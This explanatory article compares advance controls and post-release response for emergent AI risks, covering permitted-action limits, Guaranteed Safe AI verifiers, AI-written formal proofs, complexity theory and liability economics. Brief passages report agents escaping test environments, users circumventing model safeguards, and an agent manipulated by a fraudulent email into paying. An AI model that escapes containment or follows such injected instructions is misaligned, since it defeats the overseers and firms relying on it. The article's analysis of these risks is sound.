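# Emergent AI risks: whether controls set in advance are enough, or response after release is also needed

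## What governance by design and governance by response mean

Governance by design and governance by response are two approaches to controlling the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governance by design consists of the rules, tests and technical limits that developers, deploying organisations or governments set before a system is released or operated. Governance by response is the work they do once the system is running to detect failures, contain the damage, and investigate and correct the cause. Lawyers make a similar distinction between *ex ante* measures, taken before harm occurs, and *ex post* measures, taken afterwards.

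Other industries routinely combine the two. Regulators certify an aircraft design before it carries passengers, and investigators examine the wreckage after a crash. Some AI risks arise from how systems, users and surroundings interact, and may stay hidden until a system is in use. People therefore disagree about whether controls set in advance can deal with such risks, or whether society also needs monitoring, incident response and correction.

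"Governance by design" has an older and narrower meaning in law. The legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger used it in *Saving governance-by-design* (2018) for "the purposeful effort to use technology to embed values", such as privacy or free expression. They were concerned with which values a technology enforces and who chooses them. The debate about emergent AI risks is instead about when controls are applied, before or after release.

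### Tools from training to withdrawal

An AI system passes through roughly five stages: training, testing, release, use and withdrawal. During training, a developer uses large amounts of data to adjust the parameters of a model, the program at the system's core. Governance at this stage involves choosing the data and specifying the behaviour the developer wants. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, includes filters that keep weapons-related material out of the training data.

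Testing before release, or pre-deployment evaluation, measures what a model can do and how it behaves. Testers give it standard tasks, attack it, and run "uplift studies", which measure how much it adds to a would-be attacker's abilities. Developers and regulators can set thresholds for the results and require further safeguards before release if, for example, a model substantially helps with cyberattacks.

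The law can hold a system back at release. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for legislators, classes licensing, compulsory testing and restrictions on capabilities as mainly preventive, and incident reporting and duties to take down content as mainly responsive. The responsive measures apply while a system is in use, when post-deployment monitoring tracks how it behaves and what effects it has. An incident is an event in which the system causes harm or breaks a limit placed on it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not.

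Monitoring matters especially for AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight. Casper and colleagues group ten principles for agents by stage. Designers should give an agent only the access its task requires and make its actions traceable. Testers should check how it withstands attack and how it behaves among other agents. Operators should be able to follow what it is doing and stop it.

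Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends on how it chose to release it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off or go back to an older version. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. This is one reason Casper and colleagues want more research on societal resilience, the capacity to absorb harm, recover and adapt. The 2025 edition of their agenda covered risk assessment, development and control after deployment. They added resilience as a fourth part in 2026 because they judged that growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was insufficient.

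### When the knowledge behind a control arrives

These tools are hard to sort by when they act. A developer writes a content filter before release, but it blocks nothing until somebody uses the system. A response plan takes effect after a failure but has to exist beforehand to be useful. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent security, treats recovery as "a primary design concern" because designers cannot assume that a system will never be compromised. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that liability law is also mixed, because courts award compensation after the harm, but the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to prevent it. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a report for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a framework for shaping innovation "both by design and post-deployment".

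A better way to tell governance by design from governance by response is to ask when people gained the knowledge behind a control. A filter that engineers write before release and never change relies only on what they could foresee. If they rewrite it after an attack gets through, they are using what they learned from the attack.

The test also helps with harder cases, such as the software proposed in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments. The software would check each step an agent is about to take against the steps it has already taken. Reading a customer database is harmless, and an agent may have good reason to send an email outside the company, but an outside email sent after the database read may be a leak. Ordinary access limits cannot distinguish these cases, because an agent with both permissions may use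 them in any order. The software would estimate the probability that the next step would break a policy, given the agent's identity, its previous steps and the state of the organisation.

Kaptein and colleagues call this runtime governance and contrast it with control at design time. It is partly governance by design and partly governance by response, because a person has to think of the forbidden sequence beforehand, but the software can detect what a particular agent has done only while the agent runs. A human who approves an agent's actions can, in principle, notice a problem that no policy describes. But Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer with too many requests and too little time may approve them without properly checking them.

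The dispute is about how much people can learn about an AI system's risks before release, and how much they can learn only once it is in use. Putting a system into use does not guarantee that they will learn what they need. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that correction is difficult because agents cannot reliably explain themselves, and that oversight means little unless reviewers have the visibility, expertise and authority to act.

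### Emergent risk and its three sources

An emergent risk comes from how parts, users and surroundings combine, and does not show in any part on its own. The idea comes from the study of complex systems. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, take their definition from Herbert Simon, who in 1962 described systems of many interacting parts for which "it is not a trivial matter to infer the properties of the whole". Under this definition the inference is hard but may still be possible, and much of the disagreement about testing is over how far it can go.

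Paz (2025) takes a stronger view in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a theoretical white paper with no measurements. He distinguishes complicated systems, which experts can take apart and predict given enough information, from complex systems, whose behaviour nobody can infer from their parts in isolation. He considers most traditional engineering complicated and AI in real use complex, because companies, users and institutions keep adapting to the technology and to the rules about it.

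Two similar terms have different meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "emerging risks" for risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, whatever their cause. Researchers use "emergent abilities" for abilities that appear in a model as developers make it larger. These abilities can create hazards that nobody tested for, but they concern a single model.

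Interactions between AI agents are one source of emergent risk. Suppose a hospital uses one agent to schedule operations and another to order blood. The scheduling agent postpones operations when blood is short, and the ordering agent buys less blood when fewer operations are scheduled. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they keep reducing both operations and blood orders until, within two weeks, no operations are taking place.

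Another source is the edge case, a rare situation within a system's intended use that its designers did not test or plan for. For example, a benefits office's system might flag claimants who change address often as possible fraudsters. A woman who lives on a canal boat and reports each new mooring, as the rules require, could then lose her payments. The flag is reasonable for most people, but it harms her because her lawful moves match the pattern it treats as suspicious.

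Distributional shift, the third source, is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. For example, a bank might train a fraud detector on card payments with few purchases abroad. If a budget airline then opens a route from the local airport, the detector could block the cards of hundreds of holidaymakers when they pay abroad.

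A shift can occur without any change in the surroundings. According to *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), the pattern of an agent's actions can drift because of a model update, gradual changes in its instructions or an attacker's influence, while its authorisations stay the same. A system can also cause a shift in its surroundings. Kolt and colleagues give the example of programs that predict house prices. Interaction and distributional shift are one process in this case, because the predictions influence what people pay and those prices feed into the next predictions.

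### Three meanings of "sufficient"

The claim that advance controls are sufficient can mean that designers have foreseen every hazard. A single unforeseen hazard disproves this for a given system. Even if designers foresaw every hazard, they might still lack controls that work. For example, developers test whether their models can help with biological and chemical weapons, yet Casper and colleagues report that models with such capabilities are in circulation and that users can consistently circumvent their safeguards.

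A more modest claim is that surprises may still happen but the remaining risk is acceptable. Kaptein and colleagues describe organisations that run agents as aiming to get as much useful work as possible while keeping the expected cost of violations "within acceptable bounds". Nuclear power and civil aviation suggest that an industry can reach such a standard without foreseeing every failure. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that engineers cannot reliably calculate every path to failure in a reactor, so they build in several layers of protection to keep a fault from spreading. The article reports zero projected deaths from the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The 1986 accident at Chernobyl, where the design was dangerous and the operators were untrained and reckless, killed about 35 people soon afterwards, with some 4,000 later cancer deaths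 projected.

Nuclear power and aviation are evidence against the boldest claim for governance by design, that society needs no institution for response, such as incident reporting, investigators or recall powers. Both industries track minor failures closely and spread the lessons, and the article lists this among the reasons for their safety. It also attributes the low radiation exposures after the 2011 Fukushima accident to the rapid evacuation of nearby communities, though the evacuation itself caused roughly fifty deaths. An industry can therefore keep its risk acceptable partly because it responds well, in which case its record is little evidence of how well design would work alone.

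For AI, the modest claim that the remaining risk is acceptable is also hard to check, because nobody has measured that risk well. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) distinguish risk, which people assess from an event's likelihood and severity, from uncertainty, where they cannot reliably estimate one or both. They place many AI hazards under uncertainty, because the historical record is short and behaviour in tests does not always predict behaviour in use.

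### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could still control it but does not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling quote the book on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then the technology is entrenched because firms have invested in it, customers rely on it, and both resist change.

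Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised decision-makers to keep alternatives open and to prefer corrigible technologies, meaning those whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He treated large units, long lead times, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs. AI fits this list only partly. Developers have announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, but a company can replace a model on its own servers far faster than a utility can replace a reactor. Following his advice takes both governance by design and governance by response, because somebody has to build in corrigibility early for anyone to use it later.

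Experience since 1980 has eased the dilemma but not removed it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that a new technology often carries familiar hazards, such as a pollutant whose effects scientists already understand, and regulators can act on those early. Control has been harder where the danger depends on how people react to an innovation, or where its capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined, and both are true of general-purpose AI.

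Bengio and colleagues restate the problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published by the United Nations in July 2026, contains much the same warning. By December, agents from several leading companies had escaped their testing environments, according to Régis and colleagues. Kolt and colleagues add that the case for intervening can weaken as evidence improves. For example, border closures help most at the start of a pandemic, when governments know least, and much less once the infection is everywhere.

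### Four positions

A person's answer to the dilemma depends largely on three judgements: how much people can foresee, how fast harm spreads, and whether it can be undone. The four main positions in the debate differ on all three. Curl and Rozenshtein give advance controls more weight where harm is fast or irreversible, as with an attack on critical infrastructure or interference in an election. Response after release lets society learn and adjust its rules, but only after some people have been harmed. Curl and Rozenshtein expect an effective regime to need some of both.

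| Position | Foresight | Speed | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls set in advance can be enough | Designers can foresee the hazards that matter, or limit a system's actions without foreseeing each hazard | Built-in limits act at once, without waiting for anyone to notice | Prevention leaves less harm to undo |
| Foresight has limits and response must be added | Some hazards appear only in use | Many failures leave time for detection and correction | Early correction keeps many harms small |
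| Response and resilience should come first | Prediction is too weak to carry detailed advance rules | Society usually has time to adapt | Most harms allow recovery if society has prepared for it |
| Response comes too late for the worst harms | Knowing that a catastrophe is possible is reason enough to act | The worst harms may outrun any response | Some losses are permanent |

These positions are partly compatible. A person can believe that response comes too late for the worst harms and also doubt that any advance control will hold. That person's remaining options are to delay the system or not build it.

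## The view that controls set in advance can be enough

Careful defenders of advance controls accept that designers will miss some hazards, but argue that designers do not have to predict every hazard if they limit what a system can do. Similarly, a parent who gives a child a prepaid card with £50 on it does not have to foresee every foolish purchase, because the child cannot spend more than that.

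### Permitted and forbidden actions

A designer can restrict an AI agent with a list of forbidden actions or a list of permitted ones. A list of forbidden actions stops only the tricks that somebody has already thought of. Suppose a small firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and forbids it to pay more than £5,000 at a time, to pay anyone under sanctions or to change wages. A fraudster posing as a supplier then emails the agent and asks it to pay £4,800 into a new bank account. The agent pays, because no rule forbids it. The firm can add a rule about new bank accounts, but the next fraudster may ask for gift cards.

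With a list of permitted actions, the firm would let the agent only pay an invoice that matches an open order, once, up to the amount of the order, into the account shown on a supplier register that the agent cannot edit. The fraudster's email would then fail, and so would a request for gift cards, even though nobody at the firm had considered gift cards. Separate software has to enforce the list, because an agent that only has the list in its instructions may disregard it when a persuasive email arrives.

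Actions that are each permitted can still cause harm in combination. Say the firm has £50,000 on Thursday and owes £30,000 in wages on Friday. Ten invoices for £4,000 each arrive on Thursday and the agent pays them all, which leaves £10,000. Every payment was on the list, but the firm can't pay its staff. Kaptein and colleagues describe a leak with the same structure, in which an agent reads a database and then sends an email.

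The firm can deal with this by capping Thursday's payments at £15,000 in total, which leaves at least £35,000 in the account. The cap works whether the payments come from genuine invoices, a hacked supplier register or a fault in the agent. It is useful against emergent risks because it covers combinations of payments that nobody imagined. But a daily cap limits only the loss per day. If a thief has altered the register, the firm could lose £45,000 in three days, and the total loss depends on how soon somebody notices.

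### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents the most developed version of this view. The position paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. They propose that a separate component approve every output of an AI system before that output reaches the world. The approval would rest on mathematical guarantees, because testers can always miss a failure. They cite civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

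The proposal has three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the payments agent, it could be very short: the account starts with £50,000, each payment reduces the balance by the amount paid, and no money leaves in any other way. Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers, whose operating conditions they know well. For systems that deal with people, economies or ecosystems, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI would have to build much of the model and human experts would check it.

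The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The firm's specification is that the balance must not fall below £30,000 before the wages go out. Unlike the goals that developers usually give AI systems, a specification can be satisfied completely, and the system then has no reason to go further. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that society should ideally decide through public deliberation how much risk a specification allows. Regulators and outsiders could then challenge the assumptions, as they do in other safety-critical industries.

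The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification within the world model, and issues a certificate if it does. In the firm's case the proof takes one line. The agent can pay out at most £15,000, which leaves at least £35,000 of the £50,000, more than the £30,000 minimum. This holds for every possible set of invoices, so nobody has to test any of them. Real proofs are far longer, but checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, so people could rely on a certificate without understanding the AI system or the proof.

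Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10, with improvised tests at level 1. They consider the guarantee strong only at levels 8 to 10, where the verifier can show how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked, put a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, or prove that failure is impossible within the model.

Such a proof guarantees that the system will not violate the specification, whatever input it receives, provided the world model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues also show that if the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, the proved property will hold in the real world over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, that probability is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. These figures are minimums, since an error in the model need not cause harm, but they show why a long-running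 system needs an extremely good model. One remedy in the paper is to approve a system for a limited period, after which it stops or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

### Proofs about real software

In 2024, a major obstacle was the highly specialised labour needed to prove even simple properties of ordinary software. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI could take over much of this work, and it has done so faster than at least one of them expected.

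The clearest example is a project by Anthropic and the startup Theorem, described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, which are shared components that programmers use to build larger programs. The project started from existing "fuzz tests", which feed a program many varied inputs to try to make it crash. Anthropic restated the expected outcomes of these tests as mathematical properties of the programs. Claude then wrote proofs of these properties, and an established proof checker called Rocq verified the proofs.

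EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 points where a test feeds data into a library. They show that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the resulting program will exit normally without crashing, misusing memory or failing a check that its programmers wrote into it. A fuzz test can establish this only for the inputs it tries. The work took a few weeks, and Claude patched bugs it found along the way.

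The guarantee applies only to programs that do one thing at a time, on a type of processor called RISC-V, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model standing in for the Linux operating system. It also does not rule out other bugs. A library that never crashed but corrupted every photograph it compressed could satisfy the property.

Other groups published similar results that autumn. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering the whole run of a Linux program on x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had written more than three million lines of proof about the encryption in the messaging app Signal, down to individual machine instructions. According to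 EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), that proof covers only a test program for one-to-one messaging and leaves out the rest of Signal's code library.

The main public programme for Guaranteed Safe AI has moved in the same direction. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, began its Safeguarded AI programme under David Dalrymple. The programme's original thesis, from early 2024, was that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says the programme cancelled plans for a dedicated machine-learning team because he now expected general-purpose models to acquire the needed skills anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million it had set aside for that work. The programme now focuses on open-source tools that AI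 agents can use to produce verified software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids. The programme has since changed leadership, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications.

All this is good evidence that proofs have become much easier to produce. It is weaker evidence for the larger ambition, because the October and November projects proved things about conventional programs, not about how an AI agent affects the world. The results do matter for permitted-action lists, because the software that enforces such a list is a conventional program. Agents have already escaped from test environments, so a barrier without exploitable bugs would be valuable, although somebody would still have to decide what it should let through.

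### Regulating how systems are built

In *When code isn’t law*, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) apply similar reasoning to regulation. Expert agencies have succeeded in aviation and nuclear power, where inspectors can compare a design with a rule. Inspectors cannot do this with systems based on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models, because their behaviour "emerges unpredictably from training rather than intentional design". Judge and colleagues would keep the expert agency but adapt it to this problem, using advance controls to keep unsafe architectures, or ways of building a system, off the market. Building codes that ban flammable cladding work in a comparable way, because inspectors do not have to predict how each building would burn.

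A rule that inspectors must be able to analyse a system would, if applied strictly, exclude every leading AI model. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, which Russell also co-wrote, suggests a less drastic rule. Its guarantee does not depend on how developers made the core AI system, so an opaque network could qualify as long as a verifier approved what it did. A regulator could then license the network and the verifier together. But the regulator would need a world model and a specification for each use, which is realistic for a system that controls a pump and much less so for a general-purpose assistant.

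Engineers who build agents for businesses can apply a more modest version by giving an agent a fixed set of defined behaviours. For example, a language model might read each customer's email and choose one of six procedures, such as issuing a refund or changing an address, which conventional code then carries out. Testers can examine six procedures far more thoroughly than an agent that makes up its own steps. Casper and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires. This approach goes further because it also fixes how the agent uses that access.

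Fixed behaviours do not help when the model picks the wrong procedure or has none that fits. The woman on the canal boat, for example, lost her benefits because she kept reporting new moorings. An agent with procedures only for house moves and suspected fraud would have none for someone who lawfully moves every two weeks. If it did nothing, she would still go without money. Permitted-action lists are therefore safest where inaction is harmless, as it usually is when a payment can wait until the next day.

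### What a proof can leave out

Suppose that on Thursday the firm's landlord collects £8,000 in rent by direct debit and the agent pays out its full £15,000. The balance falls to £27,000 and the firm cannot cover the wages. The proof contained no mistake, but the world model assumed that money left the account only through the agent. The specification also has a gap, because an agent that never paid any supplier would satisfy it, even though the firm would soon lose its suppliers.

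Similar gaps appear in professional work, especially now that AI can write the model and the specification as well as the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), an article on a verification company's blog, describes a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a program that keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. Claude returned essentially the textbook description of Etcd's method, which passed every check but had little to do with the actual program. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored close to 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code.

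Specifications can also fail less visibly. In another example from Tolmach and Klaus, researchers gave an AI system the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding two to the exponent multiplies the result by nine. When the system translated the claim into formal language, it added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that produced formal versions of graduate-level mathematics. The proof checker could process 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original statements.

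These figures come from AI systems working with little human review, so they are not a fair measure of projects such as seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines whose specification took experts years. Tolmach and Klaus conclude that the hard work has moved from writing proofs to choosing what to prove. They also describe remedies, such as running the model and the real program on the same inputs and comparing the results.

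The proofs by Anthropic, Zellic and Google DeepMind avoid one of these gaps because they concern the compiled program that the machine runs, so nobody has to trust a translation of the source code. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people must still trust the models of the processor and of Linux. Keles wants to retire the phrase "formally verified software" and have people state which properties of which component they have verified. The case of SP1 Hypercube, a system that generates cryptographic evidence that a computation ran correctly, supports this advice. In October 2025 its developer announced a project to verify all the core components of its simulated processor, but Gunton (2026) found in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong security properties for only certain parts of the system.

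Some important properties may be impossible to state adequately in a formal language. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, notes that people can verify only a property that someone has stated, and that TLA+, a widely used language for describing system designs, cannot express every property they might want. TLA+ can express the property that at most one traffic light at a junction is green at any time, but a junction where every light stayed red for ever would also satisfy it.

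"Harm" is often the hardest term to define for AI systems. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers can substitute something easier to measure, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the substitute may stop tracking harm once a capable system starts optimising for it. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value when people make it a target.

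Emergent risks make the world model especially hard to get right. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover every future effect of the system and its surroundings that bears on the specification. In the hospital example, a verifier might certify that the scheduling agent always keeps ten urgent operations a day going, assuming at least 40 units of blood arrive daily. It might separately certify the ordering agent, assuming the number of operations stays steady. Both proofs could be valid and the agents could still halt surgery, because each would make the other's assumption false.

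### Cautious models and smaller systems

Defenders of the view have a good reply to the hospital example. The world model can include a range of possible behaviour by the other agent, rather than a prediction of what it will do, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe across the entire range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, because nobody can model people both accurately and intelligibly. If the hospital's model allowed the daily blood supply to be anything from zero to 60 units, the scheduling agent would fail verification. The designers would first have to fix a minimum order, which would also break the harmful cycle. They could do this without predicting how the agents would interact, but they would have to realise that the blood supply could vary.

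A more cautious limit also restricts the agent's useful work. In the payments example, if the firm allows for up to £10,000 leaving the account in ways it has not foreseen, it must lower the agent's cap from £15,000 to £10,000. The wages are then safe even after the rent goes out, but the agent can pay only two £4,000 invoices on Thursday instead of three, and the other suppliers wait longer. To allow for every conceivable withdrawal, the firm would have to set the cap at zero.

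Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the broader objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system able to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan would itself need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This is only partly convincing, because a system with a harmful plan needs to understand just one route to its goal, while a proof of safety has to cover every route to harm. The argument also has little bearing on accidents such as the hospital's, in which neither agent plans anything harmful.

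They also reply that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because an accountant who reads the firm's model may ask about the rent. But if an assumption turns out to be false, a proof stops applying, often without any visible sign, while an organisation that watches for failures may still notice the missing money.

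The most practical reply is to build systems that need only a simple model. Dalrymple and colleagues list several that they consider achievable soon, including DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. These controls restrict physical effects, so they work even if no one understands the AI system that sends the instructions. The synthesiser, for example, could not make a listed virus whether the order came from a terrorist, a confused student or a malfunctioning AI agent.

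Even here, the guarantee covers only what was specified. The list of pathogens may be incomplete, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and others therefore want proofs that also cover the chips and sensors. The larger limitation is that many people want AI systems for open-ended work. A company that buys an assistant to handle whatever its staff ask gets some protection from a verified DNA synthesiser elsewhere, but no assurance about how the assistant will behave.

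### Checking the model while the system runs

Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume that distributional shift will occur, partly because powerful AI systems will themselves create new situations. They therefore do not expect a proof to guarantee safety permanently, and they recommend software that watches for signs that the world model is inaccurate and disables the AI system if it finds them. Because switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous, they add a simpler backup system that can bring the car to a safe state. The backup has its own, more limited specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

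Suppose the firm adds software that compares the real bank balance with the balance that the model predicts. When the rent leaves the account at noon, the real balance falls £8,000 below the prediction, and the software stops the agent while there is still enough money for the wages. Detecting and containing a failure are tasks of governance by response. But the designers wrote both the check and the reaction beforehand, so this is still governance by design if controls are classified by when people gained the knowledge behind them.

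An accountant then finds out why the balance was wrong, adds direct debits to the world model and has the verifier check the agent again. This step is governance by response, because the correction relies on knowledge gained from use. Without it, the firm must leave the agent switched off or restart it with a model that it knows to be false. The remote off-switches that Dalrymple and colleagues propose for AI hardware also need a person or an institution to decide when to use them. Advance controls can therefore keep a failure within limits on their own, but somebody usually has to investigate before a useful system can safely be used again.

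Automatic checks also miss anything the model does not cover. Software that compares actual balances with predicted ones would catch any unexpected withdrawal, including kinds the designers never considered. But if the agent correctly paid an invoice for goods that never arrived, the balance would match the prediction and the software would not detect the problem. The firm would find out only when someone in the warehouse noticed that the delivery was missing.

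## The view that foresight has limits and response must be added

The warehouse worker who reports the missing delivery knows something that nobody at the firm knew when it set the agent's limits. People who think foresight has limits support tests and built-in limits, but expect some harms to keep emerging only in use. They therefore believe organisations must also watch for failures, correct them and revise the rules.

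### The argument from complexity

The main argument for this view comes from the study of complex systems. Kolt and colleagues and Paz each supply parts of it, which fit together in six steps:

1. AI systems, the people who use them and the companies that sell them form complex systems whose members adapt to one another.
2. In such systems some harms come from interactions, and nobody can find them by examining each part.
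3. People and companies also adapt to rules, so a new rule changes the system that its authors had in mind.
4. Designers and regulators therefore cannot list every hazard in advance.
5. A control fixed in advance covers only the hazards that its designers foresaw.
6. Controls fixed in advance therefore leave a remainder of harm that only response can reach.

Kolt and colleagues give several reasons to regard AI as complex. One is that many products run on the same few foundation models, general-purpose models that companies adapt to particular uses. A small defect in one model can appear at once in every product that uses it. A hospital that buys assistants from three suppliers in case one fails gains little protection if all three run on the same model.

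Failures can also spread from one network to another. A power cut can bring down the internet, and the loss of the internet can cause further power cuts. Kolt and colleagues imagine AI systems controlling the water supply that cools the data centres that run AI systems. A fault there could do far more damage than the same fault in an isolated plant.

Experts struggle to predict the abilities of even a single model. Developers can estimate how far a model's average error will fall as they add data and computing power, but not which tasks it will learn to do. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in a test called FrontierMath to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 model then solved more than 25% of them, while earlier models had solved 2%.

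Some AI systems are more predictable than others. Kolt and colleagues expect less severe risks from systems with few connections to other systems. A fault in a program that sorts a museum's photographs on one computer would have few ways to spread, so the argument applies only weakly to that program.

Paz is the main source for the claim that people adapt to rules. Suppose a law requires strict tests for software that decides which job applicants get an interview. A supplier could change its product so that it only ranks applicants and a busy manager approves the top ten with one click. The law might no longer apply, although the same people would get interviews. Paz expects companies to split up or rebrand products in this way, or to pass the risk on to customers. Harm would then fall in the areas regulators watch and rise elsewhere.

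This mechanism is plausible, but Paz does not measure how often it happens or how much harm it shifts elsewhere. A rule that prevents 100 injuries and causes 30 elsewhere is still worth having. Adaptation is a problem for response too, because a company that must report incidents has a reason to classify fewer events as incidents. Paz proposes treating each regulation as an experiment, in which regulators map who reacts to whom, simulate the rule before adopting it, observe its effects and revise it.

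Kolt and colleagues also want rules that change as evidence arrives, and they prefer broad standards to detailed rules that try to anticipate every contingency. But their argument supports earlier prevention as well as later correction, because the harm from delay can multiply in a connected system. If a fault in trading software affects 10 accounts on Monday and the number doubles daily, it will affect 160 by Friday, whereas an extra safeguard costs about the same each day. Kolt and colleagues would therefore let regulators tighten safety standards based on a test's interim results, before knowing exactly how likely or how large the harm is.

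### The missing premises

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a control set in advance covers only the hazards its designers foresaw. The daily cap on the payments agent is a counterexample, because it also limits losses from causes nobody imagined. People may be able to prevent harm even if they can't foresee every hazard.

To repair the argument, its defenders need to add the premise that no general limit can both stop the unforeseen harm and leave the system useful. Whether this is true depends on the system. It is false for most thefts through the payments agent, because the cap keeps each day's loss small and still lets the agent pay suppliers. It is closer to the truth for the invoice for goods that never arrived. The firm could require proof of delivery before every payment, but it would have to foresee the problem, and the rule would not suit deposits or subscriptions.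 The premise is most plausible for general-purpose assistants, because a limit that made every use safe would probably remove most of their value.

The argument also assumes that response can deal with the harms that advance controls miss. Someone must notice the failure, trace its cause and have the power to correct it before the damage is complete. If no one can do this, the only protection against those harms is not to use the system.

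Response after release is therefore worth adding where affordable limits set in advance leave some harm that people can detect and correct. How much to spend on each then depends on costs, a question economists have studied since long before modern AI.

### Why a firm may skip a worthwhile precaution

Economists usually compare a safety rule, which applies before an accident, with liability, the duty to pay for harm afterwards. Suppose a precaution costs a firm 5 and cuts the chance of a harm of 100 from 10% to 2%. The expected harm falls from 10 to 2, a saving of 8, so the precaution is worth buying. If courts always made the firm pay for the harm, it would buy the precaution out of self-interest.

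If courts make the firm pay only half the time, because some victims never discover who harmed them, the precaution reduces the firm's expected payments from 5 to 1. That saving of 4 is less than the precaution's cost of 5, so the firm skips it and society is worse off by 3. The firm would buy the precaution only if the chance of having to pay were above 62.5%. A rule that requires the precaution solves the problem, whatever the victims do.

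Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, analysed this problem in general terms. In his model, a firm spends an amount *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as it spends more. If *h* is the size of the harm, society wants the firm to minimise

*x + p(x)h*.

But the firm faces a lawsuit only with probability *q*, and it cannot pay more than its assets, *y*. It therefore minimises

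*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*.

The firm in the example has a *q* of one half. A firm with assets of 50 would make the same choice even if its victims always sued, because it could never pay more than 50.

Regulation has a different weakness. The regulator in Shavell's model does not know how dangerous each firm is, so it sets a single standard suited to a firm of average danger. That standard is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Liability lets each firm decide how much care to take, and the firm knows its own situation better than the regulator does.

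Shavell therefore prefers regulation where firms often escape lawsuits or cannot pay damages, or where they are so alike that one standard suits them all. He prefers liability where firms differ widely and the threat of having to pay is strong. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) adds administrative cost to the comparison. The threat of a lawsuit can make people careful when they cut down a tree in the garden, without the cost of running a permit system. For air pollution, writing rules is cheaper than having everyone who breathes the air go to court.

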